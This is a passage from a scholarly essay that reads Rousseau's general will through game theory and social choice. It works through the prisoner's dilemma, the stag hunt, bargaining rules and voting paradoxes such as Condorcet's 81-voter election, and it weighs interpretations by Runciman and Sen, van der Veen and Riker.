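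Van der Veen accepts the second and third claims and rejects the first. In his view, Rousseau would have wanted the parties to share the gains from an agreement as equally as possible, so a rule can benefit everyone and still be unjust. He discusses a case from the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), in which the rich persuade the poor to end a state of war by founding a state with laws and property. As van der Veen notes, Rousseau doesn't say that the poor lose in absolute terms. They gain safety, while the rich gain a secure hold on everything they own. Both groups prefer the contract to war, so it passes the test of mutual advantage and belongs in G. The first claim then implies that the contract is just, but Rousseau thought it was a swindle.

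Runciman and Sen could reply that G contains only what the general will *clearly* requires. The poor would have done better under a fairer contract, which would also have ended the war, so the general will did not clearly require this one. The reply saves the first claim, but it makes G much smaller. It removes any rule if some people would prefer an alternative that also benefits everybody, as when drivers of left-hand-drive and right-hand-drive cars must agree on a side of the road. The prisoners' rule of silence survives because any other agreement that is better for one man leaves the other worse off than if both confessed.

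### Held, Gildin and Cohen

In *The Public Interest and Individual Interests* (1970), Virginia Held appeals to Pareto optimality, which is only a test of outcomes. Even the outcome in which one prisoner confesses and the other stays silent passes it. The prisoner's dilemma also explains why sensible people end up with an outcome that fails the test. An interpretation of Rousseau needs that explanation, because he thinks the will of all often differs from the general will, and he wants to know when.

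Hilail Gildin's *Rousseau's Social Contract* (1983) is one of the interpretations that define the general will by a way of voting. A reviewer of the book, in the Claremont Review of Books' *Rousseau's Designs*, asks what Rousseau can mean by saying that the general will cannot err. Runciman and Sen can answer that the general will is by definition for an agreement that everyone prefers to having none, so it cannot be for something that leaves anyone worse off. Someone who starts from voting will find this too easy, since it doesn't explain how an assembly could discover what that agreement is. This omission hardly matters for the two prisoners, who would both vote for a rule of silence, but it matters a great deal in a town where people want different rules and know different things.

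Joshua Cohen disagrees with this approach more fundamentally. His *Reflections on Rousseau* (1986) presents three themes in Rousseau, including the central role of institutions in shaping people's motives and self-understanding. Runciman and Sen, by contrast, take each person's ranking as given and ask only what agreement would serve it. According to *Rousseau the democrat* (2010), a discussion of Cohen's later book on Rousseau, the citizens Cohen describes have private interests but give the common good priority over them.

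Suppose that each prisoner in the table cares only about the total number of years the two of them serve. The total is four if both keep silent, eleven if one confesses and twelve if both do. Silence is then the better choice for each prisoner whatever the other does, and neither needs a penalty to keep him silent. If Cohen's citizens were this devoted to the common good, they would not face a prisoner's dilemma.

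Rousseau seems to hold both views. He expects good laws to form public-spirited citizens, but he also thinks the social contract would be empty if nobody could compel a citizen who refused to obey. Runciman and Sen explain the need for compulsion better than Cohen does. They have less to say about why Rousseau cared so much about education, customs and the Legislator, since a large enough penalty would make even the most selfish prisoner keep silent.

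### Looking for the cancellation

Runciman and Sen don't discuss the sentence about pluses and minuses, but a reader could still look for a cancellation in their table. Each prisoner would most like to be the only one who confesses. These wishes oppose each other, much as the claims to exemption did on Barry's reading. If we strike out both outcomes with a lone confessor, the men are left with either two or six years each, and both prefer two.

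Cancelling the differences between the two men's sentences does not separate the good outcome from the bad one. In the outcomes that we struck out, the first man's sentence differs from the second's by −9 years and by +9 years, and these differences cancel. In the two outcomes that are left, two years each and six years each, the difference is zero. Two years each is better because the sentences are shorter, not because of any difference between the men.

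If the two wishes instead "destroy one another" in practice, each man confesses in the hope of gaining at the other's expense, each defeats the other's hope, and both serve six years. This outcome is the will of all, the opposite of Rousseau's claim that the general will remains after the cancelling. Radu Dobrescu's complaint that interpreters fail to connect the cancelling with the sum of the differences applies fully to Runciman and Sen.

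The conditions Rousseau attaches to the cancelling are harder to reconcile with the prisoner's dilemma. He asks for adequate information, but the prisoners already know every payoff and confess anyway. He also forbids communication, but isolation doesn't help the prisoners, who confess whether or not they can talk and would need to talk to appoint an enforcer.

The temptation to leave contributions to others grows with the size of the group. Suppose that ten households can each pay 1 towards a dyke, and that every payment yields benefits worth 3, which all ten share equally. A household that pays 1 gets back 0.3. If a thousand households shared the same benefits, it would get back only 0.003. In a note to her translation, Schelkle connects Runciman and Sen's article with Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action*, also from 1965, which made famous the problem that many individuals acting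 rationally can prevent a result they all want. If somebody enforces payment, the size of the town no longer tempts anyone to cheat, but it doesn't improve the agreement either, whereas Rousseau thought that a great number of small differences helped make the decision good.

In this model, everyone can be better off with a faction than without one, although Rousseau thought that a state without partial associations was best. If four of the ten households form an association that can make its members pay, each member pays 1 and gets back 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, while each of the other six households gets 1.2 without paying. With six members, each member gains 0.8 and each outsider gains 1.8.

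Runciman and Sen could say that Rousseau was worried about a different kind of group, one that uses its votes to get favours from the state. They would surely be right about Rousseau, but the harm would then come from how the assembly chooses which rules to enforce, and the prisoner's dilemma has only one rule that both prisoners would choose. Their model explains why citizens need to enforce the general will once they know what it is, but Rousseau's chapter is about how they find it.

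### The stag hunt

Rousseau described a game of his own in the *Discourse on Inequality*, and some readers may feel it suits him better than the prisoner's dilemma. Early men sometimes hunt together. To catch a deer, each has to stay at his post, and each knows this. But if a hare runs past one of the hunters, he will chase it without scruple, and once he has caught it he won't much care that his companions have lost the deer.

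Game theorists have made this into the stag hunt. Suppose there are two hunters, a share of the deer is worth 3 and a hare 1, and a man who waits at his post alone gets nothing. Neither choice dominates, because a hunter does better to stay if the other stays (3 against 1) and to leave if the other leaves (1 against 0). This is an assurance game, in which each player will cooperate if he is sure enough that the other will. Here, a hunter should stay if he thinks the chance that the other will stay is more than one in three. The two-year penalty turned the prisoners' situation into the same kind of game.

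*Assuring Cooperation* (2010) uses Hobbes and Rousseau to examine both games, and notes that theorists have usually modelled the provision of public goods as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Taylor also questioned whether that model fits people's preferences. Van der Veen's account of the fish pond allows for both games. Some people will break the quota even if everyone else keeps it. Others would gladly keep it, but they expect the rest to cheat and see no point in limiting their own catch. The second group are playing a stag hunt, and a law helps them mainly by giving them confidence that their neighbours will keep the quota too.

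This is an attractive picture of Rousseau's citizens, who would need less force than the prisoners. But it doesn't help explain the chapter on the pluses and minuses, because communication helps the hunters. A hunter who means to stay at his post has good reason to say so, and one who means to chase a hare gains nothing by lying about it. Rousseau's ban on communication would deprive the hunters of the easiest way to reassure one another.

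Larger numbers and the absence of factions, which Rousseau thought would help the general will emerge, also make cooperation harder in the deer hunt. Say the hunters lose the deer if any one of them leaves, a share is still worth 3, and each of a man's companions independently has a 90 per cent chance of staying. With ten companions, the chance that all of them stay is about 35 per cent, which is just high enough that he should stay too. With eleven, it falls to about 31 per cent, and he should take the hare. But if those eleven form a faction that always acts together, they all stay or all leave, and the chance that they stay goes back up to 90 per cent.

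Rousseau's own story also differs slightly from the game that theorists have named after it. His hunter leaves because he lacks foresight, not because he doubts his companions. Rousseau explains that these early men hardly thought about the next day. Suppose that, while he waits, a man gives a later share of the deer only a quarter of its value, or 0.75. He will then take the hare even if he is certain that everyone else will stay. He has lost nothing by his own ranking at that moment, so there is no agreement for him to regret. We can call his choice a mistake only if we judge it by the ranking he would have if he thought further ahead. That brings back something like Arrow's second ordering, which Runciman and Sen had hoped to do without.

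The citizen in Book I, chapter 7 of *The Social Contract* understands what the common cause is for, and he isn't waiting for a sign that the others will pay. He wants to keep his money and thinks they will hardly miss it. The prisoner's dilemma, the game Runciman and Sen chose, fits at least this citizen.

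## Choosing among agreements that benefit everyone

Only one outcome in the prisoners' table was better for both men than both confessing, so they had no reason to argue about which agreement to enforce. But people who could gain by cooperating often have several possible agreements and prefer different ones. Runciman and Sen imagine a country where some cars have the steering wheel on the left and others on the right. Drivers whose wheel is on the left want everyone to drive on the right side of the road, and the other drivers want everyone to drive on the left. Both groups prefer either rule to no rule.

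If the drivers didn't care which side they used, any rule would do. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) describes that simpler game, in which accidents of history led the British to drive on the left and the French on the right. Runciman and Sen's drivers are more like the couple in another game he describes, the battle of the sexes. Adam and Eve have lost each other in New York, and each must decide where to go that evening. Both would rather be together than apart, but Adam prefers the boxing match and Eve the ballet.

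Runciman and Sen accept that the general will doesn't settle which side of the road to drive on. It ranks a left-side rule and a right-side rule above having no rule, but neither above the other, so it gives only a weak ordering. They suggest that people agree beforehand on a fair procedure, such as a majority vote, with a coin toss if there is a deadlock. Everyone could accept this because either result is better than each driver choosing his own side. They say that a law made this way expresses the general will.

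A weak ordering normally allows for ties, but a test of mutual advantage can leave two rules unranked rather than tied. Suppose that half the drivers are taxi drivers with the wheel on the left and half are doctors with the wheel on the right. Driving on the right is worth 3 to a taxi driver and 1 to a doctor, driving on the left is worth 1 to a taxi driver and 2 to a doctor, and having no rule is worth 0 to everyone. If the two rules were tied, a small improvement to one would break the tie. But if better road signs made driving on the right worth 3.1 and 1.1, the doctors would still prefer the left, and the test would still not choose between the rules.

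A procedure that everyone accepts would choose among these agreements, but people can disagree about procedures too. If there were slightly more taxi drivers than doctors, the taxi drivers would want a vote and the doctors a coin toss. Both procedures are better for both groups than no rule, but the same was true of both rules of the road, so this doesn't settle which procedure to use. The two groups might agree more easily before they knew which cars they would own, but Runciman and Sen don't want the general will to depend on what people would have accepted in that position. They have a better answer to disagreement about procedures if the same procedure will decide many questions and the same people don't always lose.

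### Three ways to divide the gains

The drivers could also draw lots with unequal chances. Let p be the chance that they all drive on the right. A taxi driver can expect 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, and a doctor can expect p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. Raising p always helps the taxi drivers and hurts the doctors, so every value of p from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal. Every value is also better for both groups than having no rule.

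One way to choose p is to maximise the sum of the gains. The sum is 3 + p, which is largest when p = 1, so everyone drives on the right. The doctors lose from each increase in p, but the taxi drivers gain twice as much as the doctors lose.

The mathematician John Nash proposed another rule in 1950, which Kalai and Kalai (2011) explain in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*. The rule maximises the product of the two parties' gains, measuring each gain from what that party would get without an agreement. Here the product is (1 + 2p)(2 − p) = 2 + 3p − 2p², which is largest when p = 3/4. At this point, a tiny increase in p would raise the taxi drivers' gain by the same percentage as it lowered the doctors'.

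Ehud Kalai's 1977 egalitarian rule makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible. For the drivers, this makes the gains equal. Setting 1 + 2p = 2 − p gives p = 1/3, and everybody can expect 5/3.

| | Chance of driving on the right | Taxi driver's expected gain | Doctor's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Nash's rule | 3/4 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 2 | 1.5 |
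| Equal gains | 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Everyone benefits in every row, but the taxi drivers' chance of getting the rule they want ranges from one in three to certainty. The fair coin is included for comparison, and none of the three rules leads to it.

### Comparing one person's gains with another's

In this example, a taxi driver's values of 3, 1 and 0 represent how he would choose between risks. He would be equally content to drive on the left for certain or to take a one-in-three chance of driving on the right, with no rule if he lost. Tripling all his numbers would represent the same choices. We therefore can't tell from his 3 and a doctor's 2 which of them benefits more, unless we have some other way of comparing the two.

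Suppose we triple the doctors' numbers, so that driving on the right is worth 3 to them and driving on the left is worth 6. The sum of the gains is now (1 + 2p) + (6 − 3p) = 7 − p, which is largest when p = 0, so everyone drives on the left, as the doctors prefer. Equal gains require 1 + 2p = 6 − 3p, so p = 1 and everyone drives on the right, as the taxi drivers prefer. The change of scale moves the results of the two rules in opposite directions. Binmore describes a similar reversal, in which raising the weight that a society attaches to someone increases his share under an egalitarian norm and reduces it under a utilitarian one, which maximises a sum.

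Under Nash's rule p is still 3/4, because tripling every product doesn't change which is largest. This is convenient if we can't compare people's gains. But suppose we can, and the doctors' gains really are three times their original numbers, perhaps because they are driving to emergencies. Under Nash's rule, these larger gains still don't move p in the doctors' favor.

Both Nash's rule and the egalitarian rule also depend on what happens without an agreement. If the taxi drivers were used to chaotic roads and could get 0.5 with no rule, p would rise from 3/4 to 7/8 under Nash's rule and from 1/3 to 1/2 under the egalitarian rule. The drivers would get better terms simply because they could hold out more easily. Rawls had criticised the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite on this point. Runciman and Sen agree with Rawls that the terms of a fair agreement shouldn't depend only on how well each party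 can threaten the other.

The three rules give the same answer if the drivers can pay one another compensation and a unit of money is worth the same to everyone. All the drivers drive on the right, which produces the largest sum of gains, 4, and each taxi driver pays a doctor 1. The taxi driver and the doctor then gain 2 each, so their gains are equal and have the largest possible product. Kalai and Kalai show that the major solutions coincide for two-person games with side payments. But money may matter more to the poor, as with the harbour tax, and a poor taxi driver might not be able to pay.

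Binmore thinks the choice between the largest sum and equal gains depends on enforcement. He imagines people bargaining as if they didn't know whose place in society they would occupy. If an outside agency can enforce their bargain, he argues, they will maximise the weighted sum of their gains. If they have to police it themselves, they will make the gains proportional to people's weights, or equal if the weights are equal. Rousseau's citizens have no outside enforcer, which would favour equal gains. But Binmore's theory is about how people solve small everyday problems, such as who goes through a door first, and he says our sense of fairness did not evolve for problems on the scale of a state.

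### Van der Veen's limit on inequality

Van der Veen argues that Rousseau's general will aims at equality as well as mutual advantage. He compares a typical rich person with a typical poor person, using a single index of the goods each has, and proposes two principles. The first is to consider only laws that make both people better off than they are now and keep the poor person's goods above a certain fraction of the rich person's, and to discard any of these laws if another of them would be better for both. The second is to choose the most equal of the remaining laws.

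Suppose that there are three possible laws and that the poor person must have at least 0.45 of what the rich person has.

| | Rich person | Poor person | Poor person's goods as a fraction of the rich person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present position | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Law A | 12 | 5 | 0.42 |
| Law B | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Law C | 7 | 4.5 | 0.64 |

Law A exceeds the limit on inequality. The rich person prefers B to C and the poor person prefers C to B, so both laws survive the first principle. C is more equal, so it is the general will, even though everyone would have more under A. Van der Veen therefore rejects Runciman and Sen's claim that the general will is always Pareto optimal. He also expects a majority to choose the wrong law at times. If most citizens are poor and vote for the law that gives them the most goods, they will pass A.

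His main evidence is Book II, chapter 11, where Rousseau says that legislation should always tend to maintain equality because circumstances always tend to destroy it. Van der Veen reads this alongside the *Discourse on Inequality*. Once the gap between rich and poor is wide enough, the rich exploit the poor, the poor envy the rich, and neither looks for a common interest any more. In the end everyone loses far more than he gained from a law like A.

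Runciman and Sen could accept much of this, because they ask whether anyone would lose in the long term. If law A leads to a conflict that leaves rich and poor with less than they would have had under C, then A was never to their mutual advantage. The limit on inequality is then a prediction about where people's interests lie. Van der Veen's second principle is harder for them to accept, since neither B nor C is better for both people. He traces Rousseau's preference for equal sharing to the idea that people are created free and equal, but he admits that he cannot demonstrate this. Rousseau's remark that the general will tends towards equality partly supports him, though it leaves open what should be equal.

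Rousseau doesn't specify where the limit should be. Van der Veen notes that a limit close to zero gives Runciman and Sen's reading, while one close to one gives Judith Shklar's, in which the general will is "the will against inequality" and the people have hardly any new laws to make. He puts himself somewhere in between. He concludes that because laws that benefit everyone tend to benefit the rich more, a state keeps moving towards the limit as it follows the general will. By the time it gets there, its citizens may be too divided to stop.

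### Splitting the prisoners' table

None of these ways of choosing an agreement cancels pluses against minuses, because everybody gains and so there are no minuses. The total gain that the first rule maximises could perhaps be called a "sum of the differences", since each person's gain is the difference between what they get with an agreement and without one.

There is a way to find opposed pluses and minuses in a game. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, split any two-person game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. If the players receive a and b in some outcome, then

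a = (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2

b = (a + b)/2 − (a − b)/2

The average, (a + b)/2, is the same for both players, so it is their shared part. The other terms add up to zero. Kalai and Kalai devised this split for arbitrating between players with conflicting interests. Applying it to Rousseau's pluses and minuses only illustrates how a literal cancellation might work.

| | Years in prison | Shared part | Opposed part |
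|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep silent | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Only the second man confesses | 10, 1 | 5.5, 5.5 | +4.5, −4.5 |
| Only the first man confesses | 1, 10 | 5.5, 5.5 | −4.5, +4.5 |
| Both confess | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |

In the opposed part, a prisoner always saves 4.5 years by confessing. In the shared part, confessing adds 3.5 years to his sentence if the other man keeps silent (5.5 − 2) and half a year if the other man confesses (6 − 5.5). Adding the two parts gives the original game, where confessing saves him one year if the other man keeps silent and four years if the other man confesses. Without the opposed part, each man does best to keep silent whatever the other does, and they serve two years each.

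Cancelling the opposed part succeeds where the plain arithmetic failed. It doesn't change the total number of years in any outcome, but it does change what the prisoners choose, and with it the will of all as Runciman and Sen understand it. It also gives a sensible result for the two farmers dividing ten bushels of grain. The shared part is five bushels however they divide the grain, so once their opposed claims are removed they have nothing left to choose between. This agrees with Runciman and Sen's view that there is no common good in a pure conflict.

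But the shared part is half the total, so choosing the largest shared part means maximising the sum of the gains. For the drivers, the shared part is 2 on the right and 1.5 on the left, which again favours the taxi drivers. The method can even require someone to lose. In an example from the 2011 working paper of the same title, one player can decline to act, which leaves both players with nothing, or make a sacrifice that costs him $1 and gives the other player $3. The shared part of the sacrifice is $1, which is more than zero, so under this method he should make it. He would then be worse off than with no agreement, which Runciman and Sen's general will does not allow.

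Kalai and Kalai avoid this result by having the other player pay him $2, so that both end up with $1. They keep the opposed part and use it to calculate what one player should pay the other. In their shorter paper, two hot-dog vendors each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. One vendor earns $3 a customer and the other $1, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. If they compete, both go to the beach and make $300 and $100. They would make the most together, $680, if the first took the beach and the second the airport. The shared part of this is $340 each, but the first vendor is in a stronger position, so the opposed part is worth $100 to him and −$100 to his rival. Kalai and Kalai therefore give them $440 and $240. Rousseau might well prefer $340 each, but that split ignores the opposed part altogether. The question doesn't come up for the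 prisoners because they are equally strong.

The split also requires payoffs that we can compare between people. Suppose that a year in prison counts ten times as much for the second man as for the first. If both keep silent, their losses are 2 and 20, which average 11. If only the second man confesses, the losses are 10 and 10, which average 10. The best shared outcome is now for the first man to spend ten years in prison so that the second can leave after one, even though both men have the same preferences as before and face the same dilemma.

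Rousseau's wording doesn't fit here either, because we remove the differences and keep an average. In a larger assembly, the opposed part would be each citizen's distance above or below the average payoff, and these distances add up to zero, as they did for Plamenatz's citizens.

Kalai and Kalai's way of measuring the players' relative strength works only for two players. Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2017) defines a value for any number of players, and the published version (2021) notes that it coincides with Kalai and Kalai's when there are two. Calculating this value involves considering a contest between each possible group of players and the rest, which is a strange way to model an assembly that is supposed to have no factions. Simply removing the opposed part avoids these contests, but then factions make no difference to whether the cancellation works, as with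 the harbour exemptions.

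## Letting opposed votes offset one another

Splitting a game into a shared part and an opposed part requires payoffs that we can compare between people. Votes are easier to compare because each citizen has one, and it counts the same regardless of his wealth or how strongly he feels. Rousseau also counts votes in his passage on factions. The pluses may therefore be votes for a proposal and the minuses votes against it.

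In the town of farmers and fishermen, 60 votes for roads and 40 opposing votes would cancel to leave 20 for roads. Donald Saari's *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (1999) recommends thinking of elections this way, with opposed pairs of voters producing a tie and the remaining voters breaking it. With two options, the larger side always has voters left over, so this method is majority rule.

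Some of Rousseau's vocabulary fits this reading. In Book IV, chapter 2, he writes that *la différence d'une seule voix*, a difference of a single vote, breaks a tie, and that more important decisions should require a vote closer to unanimity. *Différence* here means a margin between votes, a more ordinary sense than the "particular will" in Bennett's translation of Book II. But a vote on one proposal produces only one margin, whereas Rousseau wants many small differences and associates a single difference with a dominant faction.

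The reading also seems to make the general will whatever the majority wants. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* mentions that Richard Tuck has recently emphasised the power of a simple vote to establish the general will, but it also notes Rousseau's condition that "the qualities of the general will" must still be in the majority. A count can't show whether they are, since selfish and public-spirited voters can produce the same margin. Rousseau tells the outvoted that the vote has shown them the content of a will they share. Many commentators find this argument unconvincing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Pairing off votes doesn't make it more convincing, because the remaining votes all come from the winning side.

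### The voter in the middle

The citizens often have to choose an amount. Suppose five of them want to spend 10, 20, 30, 70 and 100 on the harbour, and each likes an amount less the further it is above or below his own figure. If we strike out the lowest and highest figures, 10 and 100, and then the next two, 20 and 70, we are left with the median, 30.

A majority prefers the median, 30, to any other amount. If somebody proposes more, the citizens who want 10, 20 and 30 vote against it. If somebody proposes less, those who want 30, 70 and 100 vote against it. The economist Duncan Black published this result in 1948.

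These five citizens can find the result by striking out figures in pairs, without knowing it in advance, whereas Van der Veen's citizens had to know what they shared before they could remove the rest. The result is the median, 30, rather than the average, 46. Pairing off depends on which side of the middle each citizen is on, not on how far away he is, so if the citizen who wants 100 asks for 1,000 instead, the median stays at 30 while the average rises to 226.

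However, the vote that remains is still one man's private will. It wins because it is in the middle, even if he never considered the others. The median also isn't always a compromise. If the sixty farmers want to spend nothing on the harbour and the forty fishermen want to spend 100, the median is zero.

### Opposite directions

Many decisions set more than one amount, or choose a place on a map. Suppose five households are deciding where to dig a well, and each wants it as close to home as possible. One household lives at the centre of the village and the others live 100 metres to the north, south, east and west. The centre is a stable choice, because moving the well north pleases only the northern household, and moving it north-east pleases at most two of the five.

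Now suppose that the northern household lives 20 metres further east. A site 10 metres east and 1 metre south of the centre then beats the centre by three votes to two, because it is slightly closer to the northern and southern households and much closer to the eastern one. Wherever the village puts the well, some majority would prefer another place.

In "A Notion of Equilibrium and Its Possibility under Majority Rule" (1967), the economist Charles Plott explained why such cases are normal. One voter's favourite point can generally survive every majority vote only if the remaining voters pair off in exactly opposite directions from it. In the original village, the northern and southern households offset each other, as did the eastern and western ones. When the northern household moved just 20 metres, it no longer lay directly opposite the southern one, and the village was left without a stable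 choice.

On a line, two voters offset each other if they are on opposite sides of the median. On a map, or in a plane whose two directions stand for spending on roads and spending on the harbour, they must also be in exactly opposite directions from a central point. Plott's condition, which requires this alignment, is in a way the most literal cancellation of pluses and minuses in the theory of voting, but the alignment rarely happens by chance, so an ordinary assembly will hardly ever meet the condition.

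### Three options and 81 voters

The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and a founder of voting theory, devised an election with 81 voters and three candidates. In the table, ABC means that a voter ranks A first, B second and C third.

| Ranking | All voters | After removing reversed pairs | After removing symmetrical sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 30 | 29 | 20 |
| ACB | 1 | 0 | 0 |
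| BAC | 29 | 19 | 28 |
| BCA | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| CAB | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| CBA | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A against B | 41–40 | 29–28 | 20–28 |

With all 81 votes counted, A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21. A is therefore the *Condorcet winner*, the candidate who beats each of the others head-to-head.

The obvious opposite of ABC is its reverse, CBA. If we remove every pair of voters with opposite rankings, 57 voters remain and A still beats B by one vote. Removing such a pair never changes the margin between any two candidates, because the two voters disagree about which candidate is better, so each candidate loses one vote.

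Saari argues that votes should also cancel in groups of three, such as one voter with each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Each candidate comes first once, second once and last once, so none seems to have an advantage. The same is true of ACB, CBA and BAC. Condorcet's election contains ten sets of the first kind and one of the second. Removing them leaves 20 voters with ABC and 28 with BAC, so B wins.

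If we accept both kinds of cancellation, the order in which we apply them matters. Removing the reversed pairs first leaves no complete sets of three, so A wins. Removing the sets of three first leaves no reversed pairs, and B wins.

The reversal can also happen when A's lead is larger. In *A 100-voter Condorcet election example*, Smith (2014) constructs an election in which A beats B by 57 to 43. After he removes 66 ballots in symmetrical sets, B beats A by 20 to 14.

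Saari analyses Condorcet's election without striking out ballots. In effect, he averages three margins: A's over B (1), B's over C (57) and C's over A (−39). He then subtracts the average, 6⅓, from each margin, which puts B ahead of A by 5⅓ votes. The adjusted margins always rank the candidates in the same order as the Borda count, which gives each voter's first choice two points and second choice one. Here B gets 109 points, A 101 and C 33. Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, had separated a cyclic part of the vote from the rest using a method that electrical engineers apply to currents in a circuit.

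### Do the sets of three really cancel?

Two of the three voters in the first set prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the pairwise majorities form a cycle. Saari thinks this exposes a fault in pairwise voting, because the totals would be the same if two confused voters each preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and a third held the three opposite preferences. He says that counting one pair at a time discards the information that real voters have consistent rankings.

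A defender of pairwise majorities can reply that two out of three voters do prefer A to B, and that the voters' consistency is no reason to ignore this. In Condorcet's election, the sets that Saari's argument would remove contain 21 voters who prefer A to B and only 12 who prefer B to A, so they are not tied on whether A should beat B. Removing them lets the voters' opinions of C decide between A and B. If C withdrew before the election, nobody would cancel these votes, and A would win by 41 to 40.

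The original election also had no circle to remove, because A beat both rivals. In *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* (2005), Mathias Risse argues that Saari's objections to majority rule and his positive case for the Borda count both fail.

Saari can fairly say that a voter's full ranking contains information that a vote between A and B ignores. But it is strange to identify his cyclic part with Rousseau's opposed wills, because it is present even when everyone agrees. Suppose six voters all rank the candidates ABC. A beats B by 6, B beats C by 6 and A beats C by 6. Removing the cyclic part reduces the first two margins to 4 and raises the third to 8. Saari considers this an improvement, since A should do better against the last candidate than against the second. But none of these voters oppose each other, so there are no pluses and minuses to cancel.

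Cancelling reversed rankings is closer to Rousseau's *s'entre-détruisent* ("destroy one another") than cancelling rankings that partly agree. Voters who rank the options ABC and BCA both prefer B to C, so it is hard to see how their wills could destroy each other. But removing only the reversed pairs doesn't settle the election. Among the 57 remaining voters, A wins by pairwise majority and B still wins the Borda count, so the assembly also needs a voting rule.

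### Riker and the popular will

Plott and Saari analysed voting, not Rousseau, and their results only show what would follow if his pluses and minuses were votes. The political scientist William Riker did apply such results to a Rousseauian view of democracy, which he called populism and attacked in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). The Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* reduces this view to two propositions, that government policy should follow the will of the people and that "the people are free when their wishes are law."

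Riker argues in part that the same votes can produce different winners under different reasonable methods. In Condorcet's example with 81 voters, A wins by pairwise majority and B wins by the Borda count. Riker thought the choice between Borda-type methods was subjective. If no method has a better claim than the others, we can't say that the winner is what the people wanted, only that it is what they chose under that method.

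Riker also thought that people could manipulate the outcome without being detected. If three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB, someone who wants A to win can arrange a vote between B and C first. B wins, and A then beats B. The same person could have made B or C win by putting that candidate last. This should worry Rousseau, who sometimes suggests, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that magistrates would decide what the assembly votes on.

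Voters can also manipulate results. In one of Saari's examples, A has six first-choice votes, B has five and C has four, and A would beat either rival in a two-way vote. Two of C's supporters rank B second. If they vote for B instead, B beats A by seven votes to six, and someone who saw only the result would think that seven people liked B best. Riker concluded that if voting doesn't reveal a popular will, the law has no such will to express and so can't make people free by expressing it.

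Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn replied in "Democracy and Social Choice" (1986) that a populist could interpret votes differently. As Schwartzberg (2015) explains in *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges*, votes in the version of populism they sketched express judgements rather than preferences. These judgements are about what the popular will is, or at least about what the group should do.

Joshua Cohen, who was the discussant for Coleman's paper and had been working on Rousseau, defended a similar view in "An Epistemic Conception of Democracy", also from 1986. According to Schwartzberg, he accepted that Riker might be right about a purely procedural account of the general will, which defines it as whatever voting produces. But Cohen thought there could be a standard of correct decisions independent of the votes, and that citizens could vote on which policy meets it.

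On this reading, when majorities form a circle, with one judging that A is better for the town than B, another that B is better than C, and a third that C is better than A, at least one of them is mistaken, but the town may still have a common interest. I don't think this fully answers Riker, because the town still doesn't know which majority to believe, and the reply works only if votes are evidence of a correct answer. But it does show that his argument is a much stronger objection to the view that voting creates the general will than to the view that voting discovers it.

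Gerry Mackie gives a more practical reply in *Democracy Defended* (2003). He argues that circles, control of the agenda and strategic voting are not frequent, harmful or irremediable enough to undermine democracy, and he disputes almost all of Riker's historical examples. Ingham (2013) describes this kind of factual challenge as the main line of response to Riker. If Mackie is right, Rousseau's assembly may seldom face a circle. But two reasonable methods can pick different winners even without a circle, as they do for Condorcet's 81 voters.

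### Votes and the rest of Rousseau's chapter

Votes have a common measure, and opposed votes cancel exactly when there are two options, but we couldn't say the same of interests. With three options, it becomes unclear which votes are opposites, and if votes can differ in two directions, there may be hardly any exact opposites to pair. This reading also doesn't fit the d'Argenson footnote, because offsetting votes don't produce an agreement between the people who cast them.

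The sum of the differences would be the margin of victory. This gives Rousseau's phrase a plain meaning, but as the example of the farmers and fishermen showed, a margin need not be a common interest. If the votes were judgements about the good of the town, the margin might be better evidence of a common interest, but only because of the quality of the judgements, not the cancelling.

Rousseau's ban on communication makes some sense here, because the two supporters of C need to know roughly how the others will vote before they can tell that switching to B will help. Large numbers help less, since sixty votes against forty give the same result as 6,000 against 4,000. On a map, a large population spread evenly around a centre would come close to Plott's condition, since about half would live on each side of any line through that centre, but one clustered in three villages might not. If votes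 only record what people want, information has no role, because ignorant votes cancel as well as informed ones.

Factions change the result. Suppose that 99 citizens form three factions of 33, and that all the members of each faction vote as its majority decides. A proposal then needs 17 supporters in each of two factions, so 34 citizens can impose it on the other 65. Without factions it would need 50. Dissenters' votes are offset within their own faction, before they can be added to the votes of people elsewhere who agree with them. If one faction has 50 members, 26 of them can decide for all 99 citizens, however the other factions vote. This explains why Rousseau thought no factions best and a dominant one worst. It doesn't explain why he preferred many equal factions to a few, because with 33 factions of three, a proposal needs two supporters in each of 17 factions, which is again 34 citizens.

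## Letting errors of judgement offset one another in a large assembly

In Book IV, chapter 2, Rousseau treats a vote as the answer to a question that has a right answer, which makes a citizen's knowledge matter more. When a law comes before the assembly, the people are asked whether it conforms to the general will, which is theirs, and not whether they approve of it. Each citizen gives his opinion by voting, and the count shows what the general will is. If the other side wins, this "proves nothing except that I was mistaken", in the translation quoted in *Three General Wills in Rousseau*. Rousseau adds that if the mistaken voter had won, that voter would have done something other than what he wanted.

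The pluses and minuses could be mistakes. If one citizen overestimates what a harbour would be worth to the town and another underestimates it, their errors offset each other. Book II, chapter 3 also begins with people failing to see what is good for them.

### Errors around the common interest

Suppose that there is a best amount for the town to spend on the harbour, μ, and that citizen i judges it to be μ + dᵢ, where dᵢ is his error. The average judgement of n citizens is then

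μ + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n

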